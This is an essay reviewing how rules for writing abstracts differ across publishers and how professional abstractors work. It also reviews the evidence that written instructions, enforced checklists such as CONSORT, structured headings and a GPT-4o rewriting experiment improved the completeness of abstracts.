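Unlike most rules about omission, which concern material in the source, this rule requires the writer to tell readers about something the source lacks. Ware and colleagues apply it to a review of mouth and throat exercises for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The original conclusions did not mention harms, so readers could easily have assumed that the exercises were safe. The revised version adds that none of the studies reported harms and that it was unclear whether all of them had checked for any.

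Another rule bans the numerical results of a single study from the abstract. Ware and colleagues illustrate it with a trial of the drug D-cycloserine in 67 autistic children. The original abstract gave estimates for six outcomes, including a risk ratio of 0.32 for dropping out of the trial. The interval ran from 0.01 to 7.68, so the drug might have made dropping out a hundred times less likely or nearly eight times more likely. Ware and colleagues removed all six estimates, arguing that printing such numbers almost always draws too much attention to them.

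ISO would have kept the numbers and their margins. Its rule differs from Cochrane's because it assumes that readers who see a wide margin will discount the number, while Cochrane's assumes that many will not.

The ban also conflicts with another Cochrane rule, which requires abstracts to always report the most significant adverse effects. The original D-cycloserine abstract gave a result for serious adverse events. The revised results mention only that the certainty was low "for all outcomes", so a reader cannot tell that the trial measured harms. The guide does not explain which rule takes priority.

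### Four decades of rules at ERIC

ERIC, the US government's database of education research, has rewritten its instructions several times. According to Gibson, its 1980 manual told abstractors to save space by deleting phrases such as "It was found that" and "The purpose of this report is". Gibson's study casts doubt on that advice. Students at Brighton Polytechnic wrote 42 abstracts, and readers ranked different abstracts of the same source and explained their choices. The readers tended to respond well to the kind of phrase that ERIC deleted. This doesn't prove that such phrases helped them understand the abstracts, but Gibson could find no reader tests that supported ERIC's rule either.

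In the 1992 edition of the manual, *Abstracting/Annotating* (Brandhorst, 1992) covered a document's findings, its author's viewpoint, and its intended audience and use. Teachers choosing a textbook, for example, would want to know whom it was for. The manual also had special rules for curriculum guides, speeches, textbooks and tests. In March 2006, ERIC invited contributors to submit structured abstracts and gave them a template with elements such as background, research design and conclusions (ERIC, 2006).

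ERIC's current instructions, *Guidance on Writing Abstracts*, are written for authors. They call for one paragraph of 150 to 500 words that covers purpose, methods, results, implications and additional materials such as appendixes. These main elements no longer include viewpoint and intended audience, and they suit a research report better than a textbook. ERIC's sample abstract opens with "The purpose of this study was to", almost exactly the phrase that abstractors had to delete in 1980.

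The sample describes a study that followed pupils learning English in Arizona over six school years. It reports lower pass rates for pupils in higher grades and for those eligible for special education. It then recommends more support for the lowest-performing groups, adding boys and pupils eligible for school lunch programs to the list, although it gives no results for either. ERIC asks writers to show how the results connect to policy and practice, and here a reader has to infer two of the results from the recommendation.

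Many education journals asked for less than ERIC does. Of the 150 with the highest impact factors in 2014, only 11 had websites that explicitly required a structured abstract. About 83% of the others gave no specific instructions on abstract content. In a random sample of 189 abstracts of research articles from these journals, 14% gave no findings and 39% gave no conclusions or implications, even though a bare statement that the article discusses policy implications earned credit. These figures don't establish that the missing instructions caused the omissions, because they aren't broken down by whether the journal had content rules.

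### Readers, costs and taste

Some of the conflicts clearly reflect different readers. Cochrane asks for up to 100 words of background on the condition and the treatment, for a general medical reader who may know little about either. *How to write summaries/abstracts*, a set of instructions for an e-mail service, rules out general introductions because its readers are policymakers and practitioners who know their subject.

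Knowing who will read a summary is not enough to determine how it should be written, though. The e-mail service reasons that its readers are busy and impatient, but it asks for about 400 words, five times LISA's upper limit. Librarians are unlikely to be so much busier that this explains the difference. Readers with the same purpose can also want different things. When Gibson asked people to rank abstracts of the same document, their agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) ranged from 0.11 to 0.60, depending on the document.

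Costs explain other differences. Wheatley and Armstrong point out that longer abstracts cost more to produce and store, and more to print and distribute on paper. Using the author's abstract saves an abstractor's time, which probably matters more to the publisher than to anyone searching the database. Some instructions also served the publisher's own staff. *Instructions for Submitting Abstracts* (Binggeli, 1997), a manual for the International Nuclear Information System, was partly for people who used abstracts to decide which borderline documents belonged in the database.

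A fair number of the remaining differences are matters of convention. Cochrane asks for "we" in the results, while ERIC forbids it. The Royal Society of Chemistry banned "can't" and "isn't". Ware and colleagues keep the list of outcomes out of an abstract's objectives because they think it fits better in the methods section, and they admit that this contradicts Cochrane's standards for reviews. Both rules come from the same publisher and serve the same readers, so only the rule-writers' preferences differ.

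Rules about which facts to include are generally the easiest to trace to readers' needs, and rules about grammar are the hardest. But some choices of wording, such as "probably" or "may", are more than a matter of taste. A stated reason helps editors tell whether a rule serves readers or reflects taste, and recognize when it no longer applies. For example, if Cochrane's readers no longer knew its standard methods, an editor could see from the guide that the short description of the search was no longer justified.

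### The unwritten part of the instructions

Written instructions were only part of what abstractors learned. Wheatley and Armstrong cite a 1994–95 industry survey in which formal training often lasted three to six months. Supervisors then reviewed the work closely until they were satisfied with it. A publisher with a two-page guide might have had stricter rules than one with an 80-page guide, because supervisors could pass on rules by correcting drafts. Comparing only the written guides would miss these rules and could make two publishers' abstracts seem more or less alike than they were.

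A publisher may also not enforce its own instructions. The submission page of the *Journal of Research in Reading* required structured abstracts, but the journal published unstructured ones.

*A Textual Abstracting Technique* reports a test of whether its guidelines for abstracts of scientific and technical material produced consistent results. Three abstractors worked on six technical papers, and an expert judged their versions of 13 subsections to be 88% consistent, meaning that they contained identical information. That is high agreement for a task with so many acceptable answers, although it comes from one judge and a handful of papers. Abstractors who follow the same rule can also agree because they all leave out the same important finding.

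## How professional abstractors worked

Manuals for abstractors describe the finished abstract at length but give little advice on producing one. Gibson found that one 120-page manual devoted slightly under four pages to how to go about the task. Researchers had to watch abstractors work to learn what they did between opening a document and finishing the abstract.

### Six experts thinking aloud

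The fullest observations of professional abstractors come from Brigitte Endres-Niggemeyer, an information scientist at the Polytechnic of Hannover. She recorded six of them, four German and two American, thinking aloud as they worked. Each completed nine summarizing jobs, according to *Making Cognitive Summarization Agents Work In A Real-World Domain* (Endres-Niggemeyer and Wansorra, 2004). The six prepared records for bibliographic databases, so "summarizing" also included classifying documents and indexing them, which means assigning subject terms.

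Endres-Niggemeyer and Neugebauer (1998) report in *Professional summarizing* that a single job could take up to 140 working steps. In each step the expert dealt with one item, which might be a whole document, a paragraph or a single word. Pauses and interjections in the recording marked the boundaries between steps. Endres-Niggemeyer compared the recordings with the source documents, the experts' notes, their drafts and the final versions. She then explained each step as several strategies working together. A strategy was a procedure that the experts used repeatedly for some goal. She drew the strategies from the recordings instead of starting with a fixed list, although an existing theory of how people understand texts guided her interpretation.

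As Endres-Niggemeyer, in *SimSum*, reports, the result was a toolbox of 552 strategies. The experts shared some of them widely:

| Experts who used the strategy | Number of strategies | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| all six | 83 | 15% |
| five | 60 | 11% |
| four | 62 | 11% |
| three | 79 | 14% |
| two | 101 | 18% |
| one | 167 | 30% |

The figures in the table imply that each expert used, on average, about 275 of the 552 strategies. Of those 275, 83 were common to all six experts and only about 28 were used by that expert alone. The six therefore had more in common than the bottom row suggests. They may have shared even more strategies, because an expert could know one but not need it in nine jobs.

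Six people are too few to establish how many strategies experts use. Removing any one of them would shorten the list by about 28 strategies on average, so a seventh expert would probably have added a couple of dozen. The total also depends on how finely the researcher divides the work, since checking the table of contents and checking the headings could count as one strategy or two.

Thinking aloud can miss or distort parts of an abstractor's work. An experienced abstractor may reject an irrelevant paragraph at a glance and have nothing to say about it. Talking may also slow people down and make their work more orderly than usual. The notes and drafts offer a partial check, since a deleted sentence is visible even if no one explained the deletion. But even a perfect record of what experts did would not establish which strategies made their abstracts better, since some may have been only habits.

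### From the first glance to the final draft

Endres-Niggemeyer built a computer simulation, SimSum, that acts out 20 of the recorded working steps. Each strategy became a small program, or "agent", which appears on the screen as an animal. Bees explore the document, ladybirds judge relevance and spiders build the summary. The main classes of strategy were:

- **planning and control**, which decide what to do next and start the other strategies
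- **exploration**, which finds out what the document contains and how its parts fit together
- **relevance assessment**, which picks out the statements that deserve a place in the summary
- **text construction**, which assembles those statements
- **quality enhancement**, which improves the draft

Other classes dealt with wording and general knowledge.

The experts used catchwords, page design, tables of contents and indexes to find promising passages of about a paragraph, rather than reading documents evenly from beginning to end. They read those passages very carefully, looked up whatever remained unclear, and chose units of about a sentence for their own records. Their strategies included rejecting documents outside their users' interests and dropping repeated material, which saves space without losing information.

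The abstractors mostly built the summary by cutting and pasting from the source, and seldom wrote their own sentences. The extract might then need only light editing. This method would have suited the publisher of the library science database LISA, which encouraged extracts, but not the Royal Society of Chemistry, which told its abstractors to avoid the author's phrases.

Researchers who study students treat copying as a sign of inexperience. In *Macrorules for Summarizing Texts*, Brown and Day (1983) found that fifth and seventh graders tended to copy some parts of a text and delete the rest. College rhetoric teachers were better than first-year students at combining information from different paragraphs, and more inclined to use their own words. Professional abstractors also copied, but most of their skill probably went into choosing what to copy. Copying also makes an abstract less likely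 to include a claim that the author never made, though it can still mislead if the abstractor leaves out a qualification in the next sentence.

### Following the author's cues

One of SimSum's examples is the introduction to a paper on heavy metals in forest trees. The paper is part of a project that aims to trace how trees absorb metals from the air and the ground and redistribute them internally. According to the introduction, most of the trees came from polluted areas. Earlier studies had covered places such as the Black Forest, while this paper covers trees near Stolberg, where a lot of pollution comes from the air.

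The first relevance strategy looks for phrases with which authors announce what matters. In SimSum it works as follows:

1. The program takes the text as a series of short coded statements. Statement 4 is that heavy metals from the ground and the air pollute forest trees. Statement 5 is that the project investigates statement 4.
2. It compares each statement with a dictionary of cue patterns. "The project investigates X" is in the dictionary, with a note that X is the theme of the document.
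3. Statement 5 fits the pattern, and X is statement 4.
4. The program labels statement 4 as the document's theme and puts it on a shared list of relevant statements, where other strategies can use it.

The cue shows a statement's role in the paper as well as its importance. "The researchers selected X" marks a method, so the abstractor lists the choice of trees from polluted areas as a method. A statement that past research concentrated on X marks background, which would fit the remark about the Black Forest. The abstractor can use these labels to find the purpose and methodology that the published standards require.

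The weakness of this strategy is that it depends on the author. The Welding Institute required abstractors to name the type of steel because authors often mentioned it only in passing, and a passing mention has no cue phrase. An author can also announce a minor result as a major one.

### Testing a statement against the theme

The second strategy can find statements that the author did not announce. The abstractor checks whether a statement connects to what they already think the document is about. Suppose the theme so far is that heavy metals pollute forest trees, and the candidate is statement 4.

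1. The program tries to connect the candidate to the theme through one of a few fixed relations. The candidate might elaborate the theme, restate it, give its purpose, give a cause or result, or provide an example.
2. Here, the candidate repeats all three concepts in the theme: heavy metals, pollution and forest trees.
3. It also adds something new, namely that the metals come from the ground and the air.
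4. Repetition with added detail counts as elaboration, so the program accepts the candidate as relevant and attaches it.

The theme now includes the two sources of pollution, and the program tests the next candidate statement against this longer theme. A statement about airborne metals near Stolberg would have more to connect to than at the start. A statement that fits none of the relations fails this test, but another strategy may still select it.

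The result depends on the theme the abstractor starts with. In a later system for bone marrow transplant doctors, Endres-Niggemeyer and Wansorra tested statements against the doctor's question instead of the document's theme. A side remark could then pass while a statement central to the paper failed. The three industries' abstracts of the paper on flames differ for the same reason.

SimSum leaves out a large part of the work. Its developers had coded the forest-trees text as statements beforehand, and Endres-Niggemeyer acknowledges that the agent responsible for understanding "fakes text comprehension". About half of the agents were placeholders of this sort. The simulation shows that the strategies can reproduce selected steps once a person has interpreted the text, but it could not handle an unfamiliar document.

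### Cremmins on analytical reading

Edward Cremmins, who chaired the committee behind the 1997 American standard, had earlier written a textbook, *The Art of Abstracting* (1982). In it he taught a three-stage method of analytical reading, which he refined in a later edition. He held that a good abstractor must analyze the source thoroughly, write and edit well, and follow the rules and conventions of abstracting. He assumed that his readers already understood scientific and technical writing well.

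His evidence was about 30 years of experience as an abstractor, editor and teacher. That gave him longer experience of the work than 54 recorded jobs could provide, but a teacher describes how people ought to read and may remember the process as more orderly than it is.

The recordings fit his account in that the experts read their chosen passages with great care, but differ from it in how much of the document they read that way. Endres-Niggemeyer (1994), in *Summarising Text for Intelligent Communication*, reports that professional abstractors do not think they always need to understand a text fully, but do think they need to interpret it actively, using what they already know. A metallurgist can skim a standard description of a furnace because it contains nothing unexpected, while a newcomer has to read all of it to find that out.

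Opinions have differed on where that knowledge should come from. The chapter *What does an abstractor have to know?* in *Abstracts and Abstracting* cites the view that it is better to teach a specialist to abstract than to teach an abstractor the subject. It adds that librarians and others without specialist training have still produced acceptable abstracts.

### The objection from tacit knowledge

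Abstracting seems to require a good deal of tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can use but cannot fully put into words. This suggests an objection to written specifications in general. ISO 214 and its American counterpart each give their rules in four or five pages, which cannot contain 552 strategies. Under these rules, the abstractor should state the main findings, but identifying them is the difficult part. On this view, skilled people made the abstracts good, and the standards only described what those people were already doing.

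People taught the same guidelines can still write very different abstracts. Gibson's library students at Brighton Polytechnic heard a lecture on abstracting guidelines, and five of them later abstracted the same article, about whether librarians have a distinct personality type. Their abstracts ran to 651, 323, 230, 191 and 127 words. The two longest both reported the article's main conclusion, that the evidence did not establish such a type, but one was twice as long as the other. Gibson had no group working without guidelines, so the guidelines may still have made the abstracts more alike than they would otherwise have been.

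The system for transplant doctors supports the objection more strongly. Endres-Niggemeyer and Wansorra tried to turn three main strategies into explicit instructions for a computer: checking whether a document is within scope, reading selectively with a question in mind, and removing repetition. Applying even these briefly stated strategies required extensive knowledge of the subject, so the researchers supplied about 4,500 concepts and 4,800 statements relating those concepts for this one medical specialty. They still judged the system's performance far from satisfactory.

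The figure of 552 is weaker support than it appears. It combines the strategies of six people, who each used about half of them, and it includes strategies for indexing and classifying. Endres-Niggemeyer also described all 552 in writing, so only the judgement needed to apply them is tacit, such as recognizing that a sentence about Stolberg elaborates the theme.

### A standard for the product

Defenders of written standards can reply that a standard specifies the product and leaves the process to skill. A standard for screws gives the dimensions of the thread but not the method of cutting it, and it still affects the screws that machinists make. Cremmins's career fits this division, since he wrote a 150-page book about the process and led the committee for a short standard on the result.

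Knowledge of the process would not replace such a standard either, because researchers could describe in considerable detail how experts worked without being able to define what the experts were aiming at. Cremmins, Endres-Niggemeyer and Harold Borko, who had surveyed publishers' instructions three decades earlier, spoke on the same afternoon at a 1993 research seminar in Germany. *Summarizing Text for Intelligent Communication* (Endres-Niggemeyer, Hobbs and Sparck Jones, 1995) lists Endres-Niggemeyer's talk as "An Empirical Process Model of Abstracting". In the seminar's opening session, however, the definition of an optimal summary was named as an unsolved problem.

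The reply is easiest to test one rule at a time. A rule adds something if it asks for content that an abstractor skilled at finding the main points might still leave out, and if a checker can apply it without knowing how the abstractor worked. Several of the written rules pass:

- ISO's rule on accuracy requires the margin in "130 ± 10 kbar". Finding the main result does not by itself oblige anyone to keep the margin.
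- ISO's rule on collateral information covers incidental findings such as new compounds. A finding of this kind may have neither a cue phrase nor a connection to the theme, so both relevance strategies would miss it.
- Cochrane's rule on harms requires a statement that the studies did not report any. An abstractor who only selects sentences from the source cannot select one that isn't there.

The instruction to state the main findings is much harder to check. A checker can confirm that the abstract contains findings, but deciding whether they are the main ones takes the same skill as writing the abstract. ISO's list of findings to favour falls somewhere between, because only someone who knows the earlier theories can tell that a result contradicts them. The reply therefore holds for rules that name a specific item, but it doesn't answer the objection about the general choice of what matters.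 The publishers seem to have recognized this, since many combined written instructions with months of training.

Some of what looks like tacit skill may also be a purpose that nobody has written down. Kay and Black, in *Summarizing the Wall Street Journal*, compared the newspaper's front-page summaries of six articles with summaries by college undergraduates. Both sets of summaries included the main event. The newspaper added details and possible consequences, but for each article, more than half of the students' summaries gave causes. For an article about the possible failure of Osborne Computer, the newspaper reported that the company had furloughed nearly 80% of its employees and that one potential buyer denied any involvement. Two students explained that Osborne had grown too fast and competed with IBM.

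Kay and Black thought it more likely that the two groups had different ideas of what a summary is. The students tried to fit in as much of the article as they could, while the professionals gave a brief, coherent account of its most important event. But Kay and Black also suggested that the newspaper wanted people to read the full article inside, or assumed that its readers had followed the story and knew the causes. The students had been told neither of these things. Kay and Black planned to tell new students that they were writing for the *Wall Street Journal* and to show them one of its summaries. If these students wrote about consequences, as the professionals had, then a line of instruction and an example would have been enough to produce what had looked like expertise.

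## Whether written instructions changed the abstracts people wrote

Kay and Black wanted to know whether a line of instruction would change the summaries students wrote. Medical researchers have run similar experiments on working scientists, giving authors or peer reviewers extra instructions and then checking the returned manuscripts or the published articles.

### Three defects and a randomized trial

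Pitkin and Branagan (1998), in *Can the accuracy of abstracts be improved by providing specific instructions*, studied 250 manuscripts that editors were returning to their authors with an invitation to revise. Chance decided which authors also received instructions about three common defects in abstracts:

- data that disagree with the article's text, tables or figures
- data or other information that the article does not contain
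- conclusions that the information in the abstract does not justify

The first two break the rule in both published standards against adding information or claims to a document.

Authors never revised 13 manuscripts, and the researchers lost track of another 34. Among the rest, 25 of the 89 abstracts by instructed authors were defective (28%), compared with 30 of 114 in the control group (26%). The P value was 0.78, so a gap at least this large would be common even if the instructions did nothing.

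The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval from these counts runs from 11 percentage points fewer defective abstracts to 14 points more. But the instructions fell far short of eliminating the problem, since more than a quarter of the authors who received them still sent back a defective abstract.

Of the 55 defective abstracts, 52 had a problem with data and the other three had only an unjustified conclusion. This may explain the result, because an author who corrects a table but forgets to correct the abstract doesn't know that the two disagree, and a warning against disagreements doesn't help the author find them.

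Later trials of light interventions had similar results. *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce 'spin' in biomedical literature* is a notice of a 2021 randomized trial in which Ghannad, Yang and colleagues tested an editorial intervention against spin, meaning language that makes results sound better than they are, in the conclusions of abstracts. The intervention had no significant effect. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (2023) describes two randomized trials in which peer reviewers were asked to check that manuscripts reported particular items. The published articles were not substantially more complete. These two trials covered whole articles, but the suggested explanations would apply to abstracts too: reviewers are busy and unpaid, they may know the guidelines no better than authors do, and they may have asked for missing items that authors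 then didn't add.

### Editing against a list at JAMA

The medical journal *JAMA* responded to Pitkin and Branagan's work by taking over the checking itself. Winker (1999), in *The Need for Concrete Improvement in Abstract Quality*, described the procedure as the journal's deputy editor. Starting with the first issue of 1998, the journal reviewed and edited the abstract of every accepted article against 11 criteria:

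- The abstract uses the journal's prescribed headings.
- Its data agree with the article, and all of them appear there (two criteria).
- It gives the years of the study and the length of follow-up.
- It reports negative results as well as positive ones.
- It gives results as numbers, preferably with confidence intervals.
- It gives absolute differences in preference to relative ones.
- For a randomized trial, it includes an analysis that keeps patients in the group to which chance assigned them, even if they dropped out.
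- For a survey, it gives the response rate.
- It names any other factors that the analysis controlled for.
- Its conclusions fit the results and don't exaggerate their implications.

Winker gave reasons for most of these. The rule about numbers, for example, exists because doctors and the public interpret words for frequency differently, as do doctors with different native languages. Absolute differences show a treatment's effect on a population better than relative ones. A drug that cuts deaths from two in 100 patients to one in 100 halves the risk but saves only one patient in 100.

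Before the change, more than half of 21 research articles from November 1997 had a discrepancy between abstract and text. A year later, none of the 27 articles checked had one. The data are unpublished and were apparently gathered by someone involved in the effort, and the samples are small. The true rate after the change could plausibly have been as high as 11%, though that would still be a large fall from more than half.

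It would also put *JAMA* below the range for leading journals before the change. *Accuracy of data in abstracts of published research articles* (Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister, 1999) checked 44 abstracts from each of six medical journals, including *JAMA*. Depending on the journal, between 18% and 68% had data that were inconsistent with the article or absent from it.

An editor can correct a wrong number by comparing the abstract with the tables, whether or not the author understood the rule. This check is less reliable for the last criterion, which requires a judgement about implications that Winker called subjective. The editors also treated the criteria as guidelines and sometimes compromised on them to keep an abstract short.

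### A checklist for clinical trials

Winker thought it hardest to assess whether abstracts left out essential information. A group of researchers and editors later listed the essential information for abstracts of randomized trials. Their list extends CONSORT, the Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials, which cover full reports of these trials. In *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts*, Hopewell, Clarke and colleagues (2008) explain how the group chose the items.

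They began with 27 candidate items from existing guidance and from research on abstracts. They then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds. They invited 109 people, and 63 answered the first round. Methodologists made up 40% of the respondents, health-care professionals 22% and journal editors 13%. After three rounds, 26 people met in Canada in January 2007 to decide which items to include, exclude or modify.

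The checklist is therefore based on expert agreement, like the abstracting standards, but its developers also published a reason for each item and cited evidence where they had any. For example, they ask authors to describe how the trial kept recruiters from knowing which treatment the next patient would get, because trials that do this badly tend to report exaggerated effects. Only nine of 494 abstracts from an oncology conference had included this information.

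Two of the 17 items, contact details and whether the trial is still recruiting, matter mainly for conference abstracts. The other 15 are:

- a title that identifies the trial as randomized
- the trial's design, objective, participants and setting, treatments, and primary outcome (five items)
- how chance allocated the participants, and who was blinded, meaning unaware of which treatment each person received (two items)
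- the numbers randomized and analysed (two items)
- the result for the primary outcome, with its precision
- harms
- conclusions
- the trial's registration number
- the source of funding

One of the model abstracts shows why an abstract needs to state a trial's design as well as its main finding. It reports a trial in Senegal of a strategy to help tuberculosis patients keep to their treatment. Treatment succeeded for 682 of 778 patients (88%) under the new strategy and 563 of 744 (76%) without it. The adjusted risk ratio is 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 1.34. The design item requires the abstract to add that this was a cluster trial, which randomly assigned 16 whole health centres to a strategy. Without the word "cluster", a reader would assume that the 1,522 patients had been randomly assigned individually and would trust the result too much.

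### Journals that ignored, mentioned or enforced the checklist

Five leading medical journals treated the new checklist differently, and Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of editors' implementation of CONSORT guidelines on the reporting of abstracts*, used the differences to study its effect. They scored 955 abstracts of randomized trials from 2006 to 2009 on the nine items that fewer than half of the 2006 abstracts had reported. For each group of journals, they fitted an equation of this form to the monthly averages:

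items reported = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − T)

Here t is the month and T is the month when the intervention began. D is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The slope b measures any improvement already under way, c is the jump when the checklist arrived, and d is the change in slope afterwards. A gradual improvement in medical writing would appear in b and leave c near zero.

| Journals | Policy on the checklist | Jump, out of nine items |
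|---|---|---|
| *JAMA*, *New England Journal of Medicine* | not in the instructions to authors | no significant change |
| *BMJ* | in the instructions, not enforced | no significant change |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine*, *Lancet* | in the instructions and enforced | +1.50 (P = 0.0037) |

Abstracts in the two enforcing journals were already improving, from an average of 1.52 items in January 2006 to 2.56 just before the change. By December 2009 they reported 5.41 items, compared with about 3.5 if the earlier trend had continued. The gain was proportionally greatest for the five rarest items, such as funding and the method of allocation. Abstracts reported an average of 0.42 of these five items just before the change and 2.91 by the end of 2009.

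The editors chose their own policies, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial. The scorers could also recognize each journal from its house style. But for something else to explain the result, it would have to have improved abstracts at both enforcing journals in early 2008 and at none of the other three. The finding about unenforced instructions is less secure because it depends on the *BMJ* alone.

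"Enforcement" here was fairly mild. The journals emailed authors to ask them to revise the abstract to fit the checklist, and assistant editors sometimes made further changes near the end. Pitkin and Branagan's instructions had reached authors at the same stage and failed. One likely reason for the difference is that an author can see at once whether an abstract names the source of funding, but has to search for a number that doesn't match. Another is that assistant editors could add whatever the authors had left out. Hopewell, Ravaud and colleagues did not separate the effect of the email from that of the editing, so it is unclear whether the email alone would have been enough.

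Wider evidence supports the distinction between publishing a rule and enforcing it. *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines* (2019) found that journals typically endorsed a guideline, told authors to follow it or made them submit a completed checklist, and that these strategies had not worked as intended. Ordinary editing does change abstracts somewhat. HealthDay (2025) reported on a study by Kotanidis and colleagues of 496 trial reports submitted to the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, most of which other journals eventually published. The abstracts improved in an average of 0.9 areas of quality between submission and publication, but all of them went through review, so the study cannot show how much they would have improved without it.

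### Scores before and after 2008

Most research on the checklist compares abstracts from before and after its publication. In *Reporting Quality of Journal Abstracts for Surgical Randomized Controlled Trials*, Speich, Mc Cord and colleagues (2019) found that the average surgical abstract reported 6.14 of 15 items in 2005–2007 and 8.11 in 2014–2016. In *Assessing reporting quality of randomized controlled trial abstracts in psychiatry*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2017) found that the share of items reported rose from 38.4% in 2005–2007 to 45.4% in 2012–2014.

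An improvement found in such a comparison might have happened without the checklist. Tonkic, Rudan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of Reporting in Randomized Controlled Trial Abstracts*, demonstrated this with 606 abstracts about diabetic foot disease. The median score rose from 35% before 2008 to 41% afterwards, a highly significant difference. But splitting the abstracts at any of six other years also gave a significant improvement, even at 2003 and 2005, before the checklist existed. In a model like the one for the five journals, scores were already rising by 0.63 percentage points a year before 2008, with no significant jump in that year and no significant change in slope after it.

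A general upward trend may be less of a concern for the surgical figures, because Speich and colleagues saw no such trend from year to year in their data. But they had no abstracts from 2008 to 2013, when scores could have risen gradually. In psychiatry, scores rose by about seven percentage points both in journals that endorsed CONSORT and in those that didn't. A general trend would produce this pattern, but a published checklist could also influence authors whose own journal never mentions it.

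The averages hide large differences between items. The table gives the share of abstracts that reported each item before and after the checklist. The three groups of researchers used somewhat different scoring rules, so changes within a column are more reliable than comparisons across columns.

| Item | Surgery | Psychiatry | Diabetic foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registration | 2.1% → 46.3% | 9.1% → 50.5% | 3.5% → 23.4% |
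| Harms | 57.3% → 65.2% | 44.2% → 33.6% | – |
| Number of participants analysed | 19.8% → 31.1% | 17.2% → 18.2% | 7.0% → 7.5% |
| Who was blinded | 9.9% → 13.4% | 4.2% → 8.4% | 20.0% → 23.0% |
| Method of randomization | 0.5% → 2.4% | 0.0% → 1.9% | 3.5% → 3.7% |
| Source of funding | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 3.3% | 0.0% → 5.9% |

In surgery, more than half of the total gain came from three items: the registration number, a clearly defined primary outcome, and that outcome's result with its precision. Abstracts may have included registration numbers more often partly because more trials were registered. Reporting of the items that help a reader judge whether a trial was biased, such as blinding and the method of randomization, barely changed.

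Reporting of harms in psychiatry fell. This may be partly because drug trials made up 65% of the earlier sample but 52% of the later one, and trials of talking therapies may have fewer side effects to report. Song and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Incomplete reporting has continued in recent years. *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials in dental medicine* (2025) reports a median adherence of 43.3% in 400 abstracts published in leading dental journals between 2015 and 2023.

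A lack of writing skill doesn't seem to explain it either. *Professional medical writing support and the reporting quality* (2017) compared trial reports in five top journals according to whether a professional medical writer had helped. The abstracts of the 463 reports covered 64.3% of the items with a writer's help and 66.5% without it. Abstracts with professional support were about twice as likely to disclose harms and 1.75 times as likely to name the funder, but less than half as likely to describe the setting. Writers were not randomly assigned to trials, so differences between the trials themselves may explain some of these results.

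### What the list allows people to count

An abstract that doesn't name its funder still reads smoothly, so nobody would notice the omission without looking for it. Researchers could count such omissions because the checklist specified the items in advance. They would have found few omissions under a standard that required only "results", since nearly every abstract has some.

Tonkic and colleagues also used the list to compare what abstracts claimed with what they reported. Of the 606 abstracts, 353 claimed that a treatment was beneficial. In 293 of those, or 83%, the claim may have been true, but a reader could not check it because the abstract didn't give the primary outcome with an estimate of the effect and its precision.

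Counting items is a limited measure because the usual score gives one point for each, so naming the funder counts as much as reporting harms. A low score can also mean that writers disagree with the rule. None of the 356 surgical abstracts gave a source of funding, which is too uniform to look like forgetfulness. Authors and editors may have thought that the information belonged elsewhere in the article.

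### Headings as reminders

Structured abstracts turn part of the checklist into headings, so readers can easily see when an author has left out the methods. *JAMA* adopted them in 1991, with headings that ran from context and objective through design, setting and patients to results and conclusions. In a Cochrane review, *Technical editing of research reports in biomedical journals*, Wager and Middleton (2021) found that structure generally improved abstracts but made them longer. They also found surprisingly few rigorous studies of technical editing as a whole.

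Outside medicine, *How (Not) To Write a Software Engineering Abstract* (Prechelt, Montgomery and colleagues, 2025) classified every sentence of 362 abstracts published in 2022 by four prestigious venues and one less prestigious journal that requires headings. Two people coded each abstract. An abstract counted as complete if it had background, an objective, a method, a result and a conclusion that generalized beyond the immediate results.

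Only 29% of the abstracts were complete. The share was about twice as high among structured abstracts, and the journal that required headings did better than the four more prestigious venues. That journal's authors and subjects may differ from those of the other venues, so the headings may not explain the whole gap. Prechelt and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used rewritten versions of published abstracts to isolate the effect of headings. In it, 64 students, researchers and practitioners each judged a structured abstract of one paper and an unstructured abstract of another. They rated the structured ones clearer and more complete, though the rewriting may also have added content.

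Headings prompted authors to write something in each section, but not always what the heading called for. Of all abstracts, 62% lacked a conclusion, compared with 29% of structured ones. When a structured abstract lacked a conclusion, its author mostly used the "Conclusion" section to add another result or repeat an earlier one. Every structured abstract included a method and a result, while about a tenth of the whole sample lacked a method and about a tenth lacked a result.

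The usual headings also fit some papers badly. More than half of the abstracts presented a tool or other artefact, and the usual headings leave no place to describe its design. Prechelt and colleagues recommend a different template for such papers.

Completeness was a minimal standard. Over half of the abstracts were vague where a few more words would have made them precise. One stated that random sampling "is rare", although the article gave the figure as 8%. Only 13 of the 362 abstracts met all the criteria, which also covered readability, undefined terms and ambiguity.

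Three of the venues set or recommended a maximum length, and the same data show that more than a quarter of the abstracts at each of them broke the limit. The journals published these abstracts even though length is easy to check by counting words.

### Language models as rewriters and checkers

A recent experiment suggests that lack of space is not the main obstacle to complete abstracts, although it is often a reasonable excuse for omissions. Most of the surgical abstracts came from two journals that allow only 250 words. For this experiment, Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the full text of 651 surgical trials. They told it to write new abstracts that included the CONSORT items wherever the article reported them, and to invent nothing.

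On a 25-point rubric based on the checklist, the original abstracts averaged 9.06 points. The model's shorter versions, which were about 43 words shorter than the originals, averaged 16.46, and its longer versions, which were roughly the original length, averaged 17.12. In the shorter versions, the score for randomization rose from 13% to 60% of the available points, and the score for funding rose from 1% to 37%. Much of the missing information was therefore in the articles, and the abstracts had room for it.

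The checklist seems to have been important to this result. In an earlier study, *Can ChatGPT assist authors with abstract writing in medical journals* (2024), assessors compared original abstracts with versions by two older models without knowing which was which. According to Abiola and colleagues' summary, the models' abstracts were more readable but followed CONSORT substantially less well than the originals. The two experiments used different models and trials, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

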